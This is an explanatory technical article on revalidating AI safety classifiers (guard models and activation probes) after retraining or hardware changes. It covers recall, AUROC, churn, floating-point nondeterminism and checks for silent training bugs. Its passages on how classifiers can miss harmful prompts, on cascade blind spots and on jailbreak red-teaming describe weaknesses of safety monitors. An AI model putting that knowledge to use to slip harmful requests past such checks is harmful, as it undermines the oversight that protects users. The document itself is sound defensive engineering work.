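# Revalidating safety classifiers after retraining or changes to training infrastructure

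## What a safety classifier does and what its validation shows

Companies that offer large language models use safety classifiers to catch requests for help with malware, chemical weapons and the like. A safety classifier is a learned model that scores text, or another model's internal state, for harmful content or use. When the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for review. Developers validate a classifier by testing it before it goes live. They also replace classifiers often, whether to cover new attacks, to cut costs, or because the underlying language model has changed. A retrained classifier is a new model even if it keeps the old name, so someone has to establish whether the earlier test results still apply to it. This process is called revalidation.

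### Guard models, activation probes and cascades

A guard model is a separate language model that reads the text of a prompt or an answer and gives a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta that sorts both prompts and responses into the categories of a written list of risks. *GuardReasoner* (2025) groups it with WildGuard, ShieldGemma and other open models fine-tuned on records of attacks, and distinguishes these from closed commercial moderation services. Guard models work from the text alone. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that the four it tests had no access to the internal state of the model they protected.

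The verdict is based on a numeric score. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes how to compute a safety score from two of these. Let u be the raw score of the token "unsafe" at the start of the guard model's answer, and s that of "safe". The safety score is the probability of "unsafe", exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)). If u = 2 and s = 1, it is 0.73. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores at or above it.

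An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the protected model's own computations instead of a second language model. The protected model, called the probe's backbone, computes many numbers for every token at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, are the probe's input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Because the backbone has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the addition at several hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. However, *GateWatch* (2026) notes that dense activation features make a probe's decisions difficult to interpret, so a developer cannot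 check a new probe by inspecting its weights and has to test it.

Developers often chain the two forms into a cascade, in which a probe scores all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a language model, which needs more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The cascade can also be more accurate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a probe and a language model together beat either one alone, except when the language model was the most compute-intensive of those tested. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has used activation classifiers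 for cyber abuse since its GPT-5.6 models.

In a cascade, a harmful prompt that the probe misses never reaches the guard model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts and the guard model catches 90% of those it receives. The cascade then catches 85.5% of harmful prompts, and improving the guard model can't raise that rate above 95%.

### Score, threshold and operating point

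The table gives the scores of ten prompts under three versions of a classifier for computer misuse. Every prompt and score is invented. The threshold is 0.50 throughout, and bold type marks the scores that lead to a flag.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Old version | Old version + 0.10 | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write ransomware that spreads by itself | yes | **0.88** | **0.98** | **0.84** |
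| 2. Copy a bank's login page to collect passwords | yes | **0.76** | **0.86** | **0.79** |
| 3. Break into a named company's server | yes | **0.61** | **0.71** | 0.38 |
| 4. The same break-in, told as a story | yes | 0.45 | **0.55** | **0.57** |
| 5. The same break-in, scattered through a program | yes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 6. Explain for a lecture how a famous virus spread | no | **0.55** | **0.65** | 0.31 |
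| 7. Test my own firewall | no | 0.42 | **0.52** | **0.53** |
| 8. Repair a login form | no | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 9. Sort a list of names | no | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 10. Suggest a cake recipe | no | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Recall | | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC | | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Churn against the old version | | – | 20% | 40% |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The old version flags three of the five harmful inputs, so its recall is 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, which is one in five here. Recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use make up the operating point.

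AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs, and the old version scores the harmful prompt higher in all but three (prompt 4 against prompt 6, and prompt 5 against prompts 6 and 7). Its AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

Adding 0.10 to every score leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, so the same 22 pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is still 0.88. But prompts 4 and 7 now cross the threshold, which raises recall to 80% and doubles the false-positive rate. A team that compared only AUROC would report no change, even though the classifier now blocks twice as many harmless requests. In this case, raising the threshold to 0.60 restores all the old decisions.

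Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, whereas deployed classifiers run at the extreme low end, where a serious loss of recall barely changes the average. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Published comparisons of guard models also show that a model can rank inputs well without making good decisions about them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model named LLaDA-Guard and reports an F1 score (a single figure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 84.91 for it, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.83. Yet LLaDA-Guard was substantially more accurate on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the paper attributes this advantage to more usable scores, not only to better ranking.

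The last column of the table illustrates churn, the share of inputs on which two versions decide differently. The retrained version has the same recall, false-positive rate and AUROC as the old one but reverses four decisions out of ten. Prompt 3, a plain request for a break-in, now passes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example, in which classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy may differ on as few as 1% of inputs or as many as 19%. The upper figure is the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can never exceed this sum, and concludes that test accuracy is not enough to infer churn. Churn therefore has to be measured, preferably for harmful and harmless inputs separately. On the most imbalanced chemistry dataset in *Reducing cross-sample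 prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the more common one. That result is for molecules rather than prompts, but harmful requests are also the rarer class, so an overall churn figure could hide instability among them too.

### The evidence behind a deployed version

Most developers begin with labelled test sets, which are collections of inputs that people or other models have marked as harmful or harmless. They use these to measure the classifier's recall and false-positive rate on those inputs. A classifier that Anthropic built with a US government agency for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in tests and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). However, Anthropic used the same list of synthetic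 prompts for training and testing, so the results are less informative about how the classifier performs on prompts from real users. A test with no false alarms also doesn't prove that the true false-positive rate is zero. With 300 harmless test prompts, a classifier with a true rate of 1% would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty.

Validation results also depend on who or what supplied the labels. Anthropic has its Claude models assess their own conversations for offline review, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on one model this catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations. The 78% is a share of the conversations that another, more expensive classifier had flagged. If Anthropic retrained that classifier, the figure could change even if the self-assessment stayed the same.

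The flag rate on live traffic is the share of all inputs that the classifier flags. Measuring it requires no labels, and it is a fair guide to how often ordinary users will be blocked, but it is nearly useless for detecting missed attacks. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 90 harmful prompts and about 500 harmless ones, or about 590 in all. If recall falls by half, the total drops to about 545, a change that an ordinary week's variation in traffic could produce.

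The flag rate is the share of all queries that a classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless queries flagged. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in a month of shadow deployment, which means running a classifier on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Their paper defines the figure as a share of all queries, but Anthropic's summary describes it as a rate on harmless ones. The two rates are nearly equal when attacks are rare.

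In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat the classifier, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. The result is the number of successful attacks for a given effort, and it depends heavily on who tried and for how long. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods and also started a new wave of red-teaming. The re-run amounts to a labelled test set of known attacks, and only the new wave can find weaknesses that nobody had found before.

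Outside testers use much the same methods as the developer, but they did not build the system, so their work is a check on the developer's blind spots and incentives. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for red-teaming "various versions" of their system. An outside team's finding applies to the version the team attacked, and a developer who cites it for a later version should explain why it still holds.

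Each validation result comes from one set of classifier weights, tested at one threshold on one serving system. A result for a probe also comes from one backbone model.

### Five kinds of change

Some of the changes concern how a developer divides the training work among devices. During training, a program shows the model a batch of examples, computes how each weight should move to reduce the error, adjusts the weights and repeats this many thousands of times. Large models need many devices. With data parallelism, each device holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. For example, eight devices might take 32 examples each from a batch of 256 and then average their proposed adjustments. With tensor parallelism, the devices split individual matrix operations. Each device multiplies its own piece of the matrix, and they add the partial results together. Without rounding,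 both methods would give the same answer as a single large device. But devices round after each step, so dividing the work differently produces slightly different sums, and these differences can build up as training continues.

The changes that call for revalidation fall into five kinds:

1. The same weights served on new hardware. Nobody retrains anything. Scores may shift slightly because the new chip or its software rounds differently, and then only inputs close to the threshold can change sides. A move to new hardware sometimes brings quantization, the storage of weights at lower precision, and in that case the weights are no longer quite the same. Watson-Daniels and colleagues list quantization among the updates that can alter individual predictions.
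2. Retraining with the same recipe. Data, settings and machines stay as they were, and the weights are new. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models can disagree often even after training on one and the same dataset, because training involves chance. The differences that arise in this way are run-to-run variation.
3. Retraining on different hardware or with different parallelism. Run-to-run variation is present here too, together with a new risk: the altered training system may contain a mistake, such as an average taken over the wrong number of devices.
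4. Retraining at larger scale, with more data, more parameters or longer training. The developer now wants decisions to change, so close agreement with the old version is no longer the mark of success.
5. Replacing the backbone under a probe. The probe's learned weights fit the activations of one particular model, and the activation in a given position of another model has no reason to carry the same information. A guard model escapes this problem, since it still reads text, though it may now be reading answers in an unfamiliar style.

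Updates often combine several of these changes. A company that launches a new language model on new chips may, in the same week, serve its existing guard model on those chips, retrain its probe for the new model and move the threshold.

The order of the work is the same whichever changes are involved. The developer first checks that the training run was sound, because tests of a classifier from a faulty run have to be repeated. They then compare old and new scores on the same inputs to see what has changed and by how much. They use that comparison to decide which earlier evidence still holds, and re-test whatever it no longer covers. Finally, they release the classifier in stages, starting with shadow deployment, which can reveal a mistake in the earlier steps before it blocks a user or lets an attack through.

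## How different hardware or parallelism changes a retrained classifier

A developer who retrains a safety classifier on new chips, or divides the work among a different number of devices, will usually get different weights, even with the same data, settings and random seeds. Both changes alter the order in which the devices add numbers, and the rounding depends on that order.

Moving finished weights to new chips usually has smaller effects than retraining on those chips, because the rounding differences can't build up over thousands of training steps. Guard models that write long answers may be an exception.

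### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store each number in a model with a limited number of significant binary digits. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because both additions round down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

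The table adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bfloat16 in three ways. The exact answer is 259.

| Arrangement | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One device, largest number first | 256 + 1 → 256, then + 1 → 256, then + 1 → 256 | 256 |
| Two devices with two numbers each | 256 + 1 → 256 and 1 + 1 → 2, then 256 + 2 → 258 | 258 |
| One device, largest number last | 1 + 1 + 1 → 3, then 3 + 256 → 260 | 260 |

Real sums are less extreme than this example. Most models train on GPUs (graphics processing units), and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, note that GPU programs commonly add up intermediate results in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. In FP32 all three arrangements give 259. But longer sums can still differ in FP32's last digits, and when the program converts them to bfloat16,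 two nearly equal sums can fall on either side of a rounding boundary and end up one bfloat16 step apart. Order can also matter when the numbers are small. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders and get matching results in FP32 but not in bfloat16.

A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums, and tensor parallelism can cut them in two ways. If each device takes some of the columns of the weight matrix, it computes complete entries of the result by itself, and the number of devices makes no difference. If each device takes some of the rows, it computes only a part of every entry, and the devices have to add their parts together. With C devices, the product of the inputs X and the weights W is then

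XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C.

Going from two devices to four changes where the sum is split. In the serving software that Zhang and colleagues examined, every layer of a language model has two such sums. Data parallelism has a similar effect during training, because averaging over sixteen devices groups the additions differently from averaging over eight.

A new type of GPU changes the order of addition even if the number of devices stays the same. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPU types differ in their memory and in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same multiplication differently to use each type fully. The order also depends on the kernel, the program that carries out such an operation on a GPU. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise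 Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, software often measures the speed of many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, whose block size determines the order of addition. A driver update can also change the result, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code. To know whether the hardware setup has changed, a developer therefore needs to record library and driver versions as well as the type of chip.

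Results can also vary on a single machine. Some kernels let thousands of threads add to a shared total in the order they finish, which differs from run to run.

### From rounding differences to different weights

A gradient is the set of weight adjustments that the program computes in one training step. Suppose that two GPU types produce gradients that differ only in the last digit. After one step, the two copies of the model have slightly different weights, so even on the same examples their next gradients differ by more than the new rounding error. Over thousands of steps the gap can widen. Many sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well, and Morin and Willetts (2020) point out in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* that a small difference in one computation can lead training to a very different set.

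A very small change in training can alter a classifier's predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that slightly changed one starting weight of an image classifier and otherwise repeated the training exactly. After short training runs, the two versions disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions. Changes made earlier in training caused more disagreement. Moving to different hardware introduces disturbances from the first training step.

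Changes in hardware or parallelism affect linear probes much less. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, train theirs by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a problem that has exactly one best solution. Rounding can alter the path to that solution, but any two runs that come close to it will have similar weights. So if a developer retrains such a probe on the same activations and gets clearly different weights, the likely cause is a change in the data or settings, or a run that stopped too early. Probes with several layers are not guaranteed to have a single best solution, so this reasoning doesn't carry over to them.

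### How much the trained models differ

Several experiments from 2020 to 2024 measured the effect in isolation, on models far smaller than today's guard models. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times on Cora, a dataset of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. They kept the data and settings identical, so the runs varied only because one operation added numbers in an unpredictable order. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 models had different weights, but they reached similar values of the error that training minimises, and their outputs differed by only about four millionths on average. A developer who compares two weight files will therefore almost always find a mismatch, but it does not show how many decisions have changed.

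Morin and Willetts found a much larger effect in a longer training run. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, using the same type of GPU. Half the runs used identical random seeds and half used different ones. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.0 percentage points with identical seeds and 2.7 with different seeds. They conclude that GPU randomness dominates, since 2.0 is 74% of 2.7.

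That conclusion is too strong because the 74% is a ratio of standard deviations, and only the variances of independent sources add up. The GPU's share of the variance is about 55%. The 74% is also uncertain because each group had only 50 runs, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a little over half to nearly one. Still, fixing the seeds reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by only about a quarter, so a developer who trains the old and new versions once each with the same seed can't assume that the new recipe caused the difference between them.

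To study the effect of GPU type, Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on the works of Shakespeare. They used three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version and seed, and with deterministic algorithms. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical models, but changing the type gave a different model. They state that such models can have similar accuracy yet make very different predictions.

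Distance measurements by Srivastava and colleagues suggest that GPU differences have a more modest effect, at least compared with other sources of chance. Across ten pairs of models, the average distance between outputs was 0.26 when only GPU rounding differed and 5.3 when the order of the training data differed, about twenty times as much. The average distances between weights were 1.1 and 133.2, respectively. The researchers argue from this that a client who would accept a model trained on any random ordering of the data has little reason to reject one because of GPU differences.

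This is hard to reconcile with Morin and Willetts, who attribute most of the spread to the GPU. The two papers measured different things (distances between outputs in one, the spread of accuracy in the other), and the length of training may also explain some of the disagreement. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, varying one source of randomness for a single pass through the data gave 25–40% less spread than varying all three, but after full training the spread was the same. Morin and Willetts trained for 200 passes, and small disturbances apparently need time to grow to full size. If that is right, a guard model fine-tuned briefly from fixed starting weights should differ less between GPU types than one trained for longer.

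In more recent work on language models, numerical differences made the trained model worse, not just different. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another computes the updates, and the two often use different parallelism. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They used tensor parallelism to split the generating program across four GPUs, but did not use it for the updating program. The two programs then computed different probabilities for the same text, so the updates were slightly wrong for the answers the model had given. The trained model solved 60% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 73% when both programs were made to add in the same order. The result comes from one small model on one dataset, and the model was not a classifier. But it gives developers who train guard models with reinforcement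 learning a reason to check overall quality, as well as churn, after changing the parallelism.

Averages can also hide uneven effects. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies the hardware setup, along with data and models, as a cause of unfairness, and Srivastava and colleagues list bias among the possible consequences of nondeterministic training. For a safety classifier, the groups at risk include speakers of less common languages. Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmful prompts, 200 of them in Swahili, and the retrained version misses 20 Swahili prompts that the old one caught. Recall in Swahili falls by 10 percentage points, but overall recall falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Developers should therefore compare the two versions on each slice of the test set, such as one language or one category of harm.

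### Serving the same weights on different hardware

When only the serving hardware changes, the classifier's weights stay the same, and each score is affected only by rounding differences in a single computation. Shire and Kim measured this effect on probes as a side check in a study of backbone replacement. They ran the same copy of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on two generations of Nvidia GPU, the V100 and the A100, and applied the same probes and thresholds to both sets of activations. The activations were identical to the last bit at only 1 of the 17 layers examined, but at every layer the ratio between the two false-positive rates was between 0.9995 and 1.0029. At a ratio of 1.0029, a probe that flags 10,000 out of a million harmless prompts on one GPU would flag 10,029 on the other.

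Shire and Kim had set a stricter condition in advance, that activations differ by at most 0.0001 at any layer. The activations did not meet it, so they repeated the affected analyses with all activations from one type of GPU, and none of their registered conclusions changed. They looked at the false-positive ratios only after they had the results, so they treat these ratios as descriptive, not as a test of a prediction.

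The check's ratio is a net figure, so it can hide decisions that changed in opposite directions. It also covers only harmless prompts, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. At the lower rates that deployed classifiers use, a handful of prompts can noticeably change the result. An operator can address all of these limits with little effort by scoring the same stored prompts, harmful and harmless, on the old and new chips and counting the decisions that change.

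Guard models that output a single score should behave much like probes, although the evidence for this is indirect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four language models 50 times on each test prompt, on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip, while changing the other prompts processed at the same time. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variations were about the same size on all four chips.

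This pattern follows from the formula for the safety score, which depends on the difference between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". If rounding changes this difference by a small amount d, the safety score p changes by about p(1 − p)d. For example, if d were 0.02, a safety score of 0.50 would move by 0.005, while a score of 0.99 would move by only about 0.0002.

A threshold of 0.99 does not protect decisions from rounding. Near 0.99, the formula shrinks the changes caused by rounding, but it shrinks the gaps between neighbouring scores by the same factor, so a smaller change is enough to move an input across the threshold. The number of changed decisions depends on how many inputs have raw scores close to the threshold, wherever the operator sets it.

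### Guard models that reason before the verdict

Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, such as GuardReasoner, are more vulnerable to rounding differences. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two candidate tokens have nearly the same probability, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything that follows may change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there.

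The longer a guard model's output, the more likely a change of hardware is to alter it. If the change altered any given token with a probability of, say, 0.1%, a model that outputs one token would be affected 0.1% of the time. A model that writes 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one altered token (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). Many of these alterations will be harmless changes of wording, and the verdict may stay the same.

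Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect the final answers. They tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, each in 12 serving configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic every configuration would have given the same answer. On the AIME'24 mathematics problems in bfloat16, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, while the standard deviation for each non-reasoning model was below 2 points. In FP32 it was practically zero for all four models.

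The 9.15 points make the problem look worse than it usually is, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and each counts for more than 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, only slightly more than the 0.83 and 0.94 of the ordinary models. Rounding changed the length of the reasoning model's answers much more than their accuracy. For a given MATH500 problem, length typically varied by over 2,700 tokens for this model and by between 50 and 125 for the ordinary ones.

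Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested guard models, so the claim that reasoning guard models are more exposed is an inference from how they generate text. An operator can easily check it by running the guard model several times over the same prompts on both the old and the new hardware, then seeing whether verdicts differ more between the two than within each. The repeated runs on the old hardware are important because normal changes in server load can also alter the text.

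### What deterministic training and serving guarantee

Deterministic training fixes the order of the additions, so repeating a training run exactly produces the same weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a mode for this. Yang and colleagues explain that it substitutes deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. The mode's guarantee covers one release of the library on one platform, so it does not extend to new hardware.

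How much deterministic computation slows things down varies widely. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that deterministic training of their small network took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. But when they timed large sums separately, a deterministic method was less than 0.2% slower than the fastest alternative on a V100 and about 8% slower on a newer GPU. They also warn that PyTorch's documentation of which operations are deterministic may be incomplete, so a developer should check that the deterministic setting works by training twice and comparing the weights.

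A developer needs a stronger method to get identical weights on different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues compute in higher precision than the final model needs and round after each operation. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it differently, the program records the direction, and a second GPU uses that record to round the same way. They reproduced ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly on all three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the original run and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the reproduction, and the record for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per training step. They leave training distributed over several devices to future work, so the method does not yet cover how developers train large guard models.

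A different kind of kernel, invariant to parallelism, gives identical results on different numbers of devices. Zhang and colleagues built such kernels by adding numbers in a fixed tree of pairs. For the four numbers in the table above, the tree is (256 + 1) + (1 + 1). The result is 258 whether one device computes the whole sum or two devices compute one bracket each. In their tests, ordinary bfloat16 serving of an 8-billion-parameter model gave 12 different answers to each AIME'24 problem in 12 configurations. With the fixed tree and kernels that remove the effect of batch size, all 12 answers were identical, but response times rose by 22% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as unoptimised, and other work suggests that the slowdown can be reduced. Yang and colleagues built a fixed tree into a compiler for GPU kernels, and 19 of 27 kernels ran to within 10% of their speed with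 an unrestricted order of addition. They also report that DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic end to end, which suggests that the approach is practical at large scale.

Deterministic training is most useful for finding causes. If a developer can reproduce the old classifier bit for bit on the old system and then changes one component, any difference in the weights must come from that component. Determinism also makes software faults easier to trace.

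Determinism does not show that the classifier is good. The fixed tree returns 258 every time, although the correct sum is 259. Similarly, a deterministic run on wrongly labelled prompts produces the same bad classifier every time. A fixed seed also selects just one of the many classifiers that the recipe could have produced. If recall ranges from 88% to 94% across seeds, a deterministic run might give 88% every time, and a small change to the data or the hardware could then give 93% without any improvement in the recipe. To find out how good the recipe is, the developer has to train with several seeds and test each resulting classifier.

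## Telling ordinary variation from a fault in the training system

Rounding will make a classifier retrained on new hardware differ from the old one even if everything worked. A fault in the training system will also make it differ, and many faults produce no error message. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks caused 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. A move to new hardware or different parallelism often replaces several of these components at once, so the developer should check the training system before judging the classifier it produced.

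Most of the checks below take minutes or hours. The order matters because a mismatch in the settings would make all the later comparisons fail too.

### Matching the settings

Both systems should read the same examples in the same order. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) says that the same seed, data files and mixing weights (the proportion of data drawn from each source) must produce the same batch on every device in every run. It warns that freshly collected data files break this rule, and it advises fixing the mixing weights and the exact versions of the code, data files and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). A developer can check that both systems follow this rule by logging a checksum of each batch on both. The checksum has to cover the whole batch, because each device's share changes with the number of devices.

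The effective batch is the number of examples used for each weight update. It equals the number of examples a device processes at a time, multiplied by the number of such rounds before an update and the number of data-parallel copies of the model. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives the example 8 × 32 × 4 = 1,024. If a developer increases the number of copies from four to eight and changes nothing else, the effective batch doubles to 2,048 and the model gets half as many updates from the same data. Reducing the rounds from 32 to 16 returns the effective batch to 1,024.

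Precision settings determine which operations run in bfloat16 and which in FP32. BLOOM's training accumulated gradients in FP32, which Hugging Face calls crucial. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, has its own settings, and these may apply to the wrong parameters. In one case described by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, the program created the optimiser before it had finished modifying the model, so the optimiser updated the wrong parameters. Comparing configuration files would not reveal this. The developer should have the running program in each setup list every parameter with its optimiser settings, and compare the two lists.

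### Comparing one batch with a single device

A program can have the right settings and still carry them out wrongly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for such errors by comparing a distributed training program with a trusted version that runs on one device. Both start from the same weights and process the same batch. The tool joins the pieces that the devices hold and compares activations, gradients and updated weights throughout the model. If A is a set of values from the single device and B is the matching set from the distributed program, the relative error is ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

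Two correct programs also produce slightly different values, so the tool needs a threshold for each comparison. It sets the threshold by running the single-device program twice, the second time with inputs changed at random by about one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model itself amplifies rounding error. In tests with up to 128 layers in bfloat16, a correct tensor-parallel program's error stayed at about the size of a rounding error. Two known bugs produced errors about 100 times as large, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

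TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and its companion library. It also found three new bugs, which Nvidia confirmed. Several of the bugs appear only with a particular kind of parallelism. One scaled the training error wrongly under data parallelism, and another represented tokens with the wrong vectors under tensor parallelism. To locate a bug, the tool gives each part of the model identical inputs in both programs, so an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

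The single-device version has to fit in one device's memory. BLOOM's saved state, including the optimiser's, took 2.3 terabytes for 176 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 105 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on each GPU in that project. The developer can instead use a version with fewer layers, which runs the same code but may miss faults that appear only at full size. The comparison also misses any mistake that both programs share, such as wrong labels. The mathematical argument for TTrace's thresholds assumes freshly initialised weights, but most guard models start from a trained language model. A developer should therefore measure the thresholds on the weights that training will start from.

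A stricter test is possible when the code changes but the hardware does not. Argonne maintains its own version of a training library and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, it trains deterministically for 50 steps and requires the loss (the error that training minimises), the size of the gradient and the peak memory use to match the earlier values exactly. If anything differs, the engineers search for the change responsible. Requiring an exact match is too strict when moving to a new type of GPU, because Srivastava and colleagues got different weights from correct training on different GPU types.

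### Loss curves and copies of the same parameter

The developer then trains for a few hundred steps on both systems and compares the loss curves. A large gap points to a gross error, such as a wrong learning rate, but similar curves are weak evidence that the system is sound. With the wrong-vector bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps to drift 3% from its correct value. Finding the bug that way took 6 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 54 seconds for TTrace. Even so, Jiang and Huang (2026) write in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that current practice still depends on coarse and noisy signals.

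The training of BLOOM-176B in 2022 shows that a fault can go unnoticed for a long time while the loss curve looks normal. BLOOM is an open language model that Hugging Face and its partners trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The GPUs supported the bfloat16 number format, so an engineer wrote a new optimiser to use it. Tensor parallelism splits the large layers across GPUs, but each GPU keeps a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale activations. These copies should always be identical.

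The new optimiser had a bug in gradient clipping, a step that shrinks unusually large gradients. When each GPU held a full copy of a layer, the optimiser clipped the gradient on the first GPU only. The copies therefore received different updates and drifted apart, while loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed after 10 days, while investigating another error. The repair took another four days according to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' slides, but another 12 according to their paper.

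A direct comparison of the copies would have exposed the fault within a few steps. The comparison needs no tolerance, because devices that apply the same update to the same values should get bit-identical results. The developer first has to establish which values should be the same on every device. Adept, a company that found a hardware fault while training its own models, does this by writing data-parallel training as three equations that mark each quantity as local to one machine or equal on all of them. All the weights should be equal after every update under plain data parallelism, but only those in layers that the devices do not split should be equal under tensor parallelism.

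TrainCheck, a tool from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, derives such rules automatically by observing training programs known to work, then monitors new runs for violations. It caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). The 20 errors all had well-documented causes, so they may be easier to catch than the errors a developer will meet next. But TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries, so it can catch faults that its makers did not have in mind.

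### Saving, reloading and rescoring

The deployed classifier is loaded from a saved file, often on fewer devices than were used to train it. Merging the GPUs' pieces into one file would have exposed BLOOM's fault, if nothing had earlier, because it requires choosing between conflicting copies of the same weights. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model with four-way tensor parallelism. Merging the weights raised validation loss by 1.14% after 2,000 steps and by 3.05% after 4,000.

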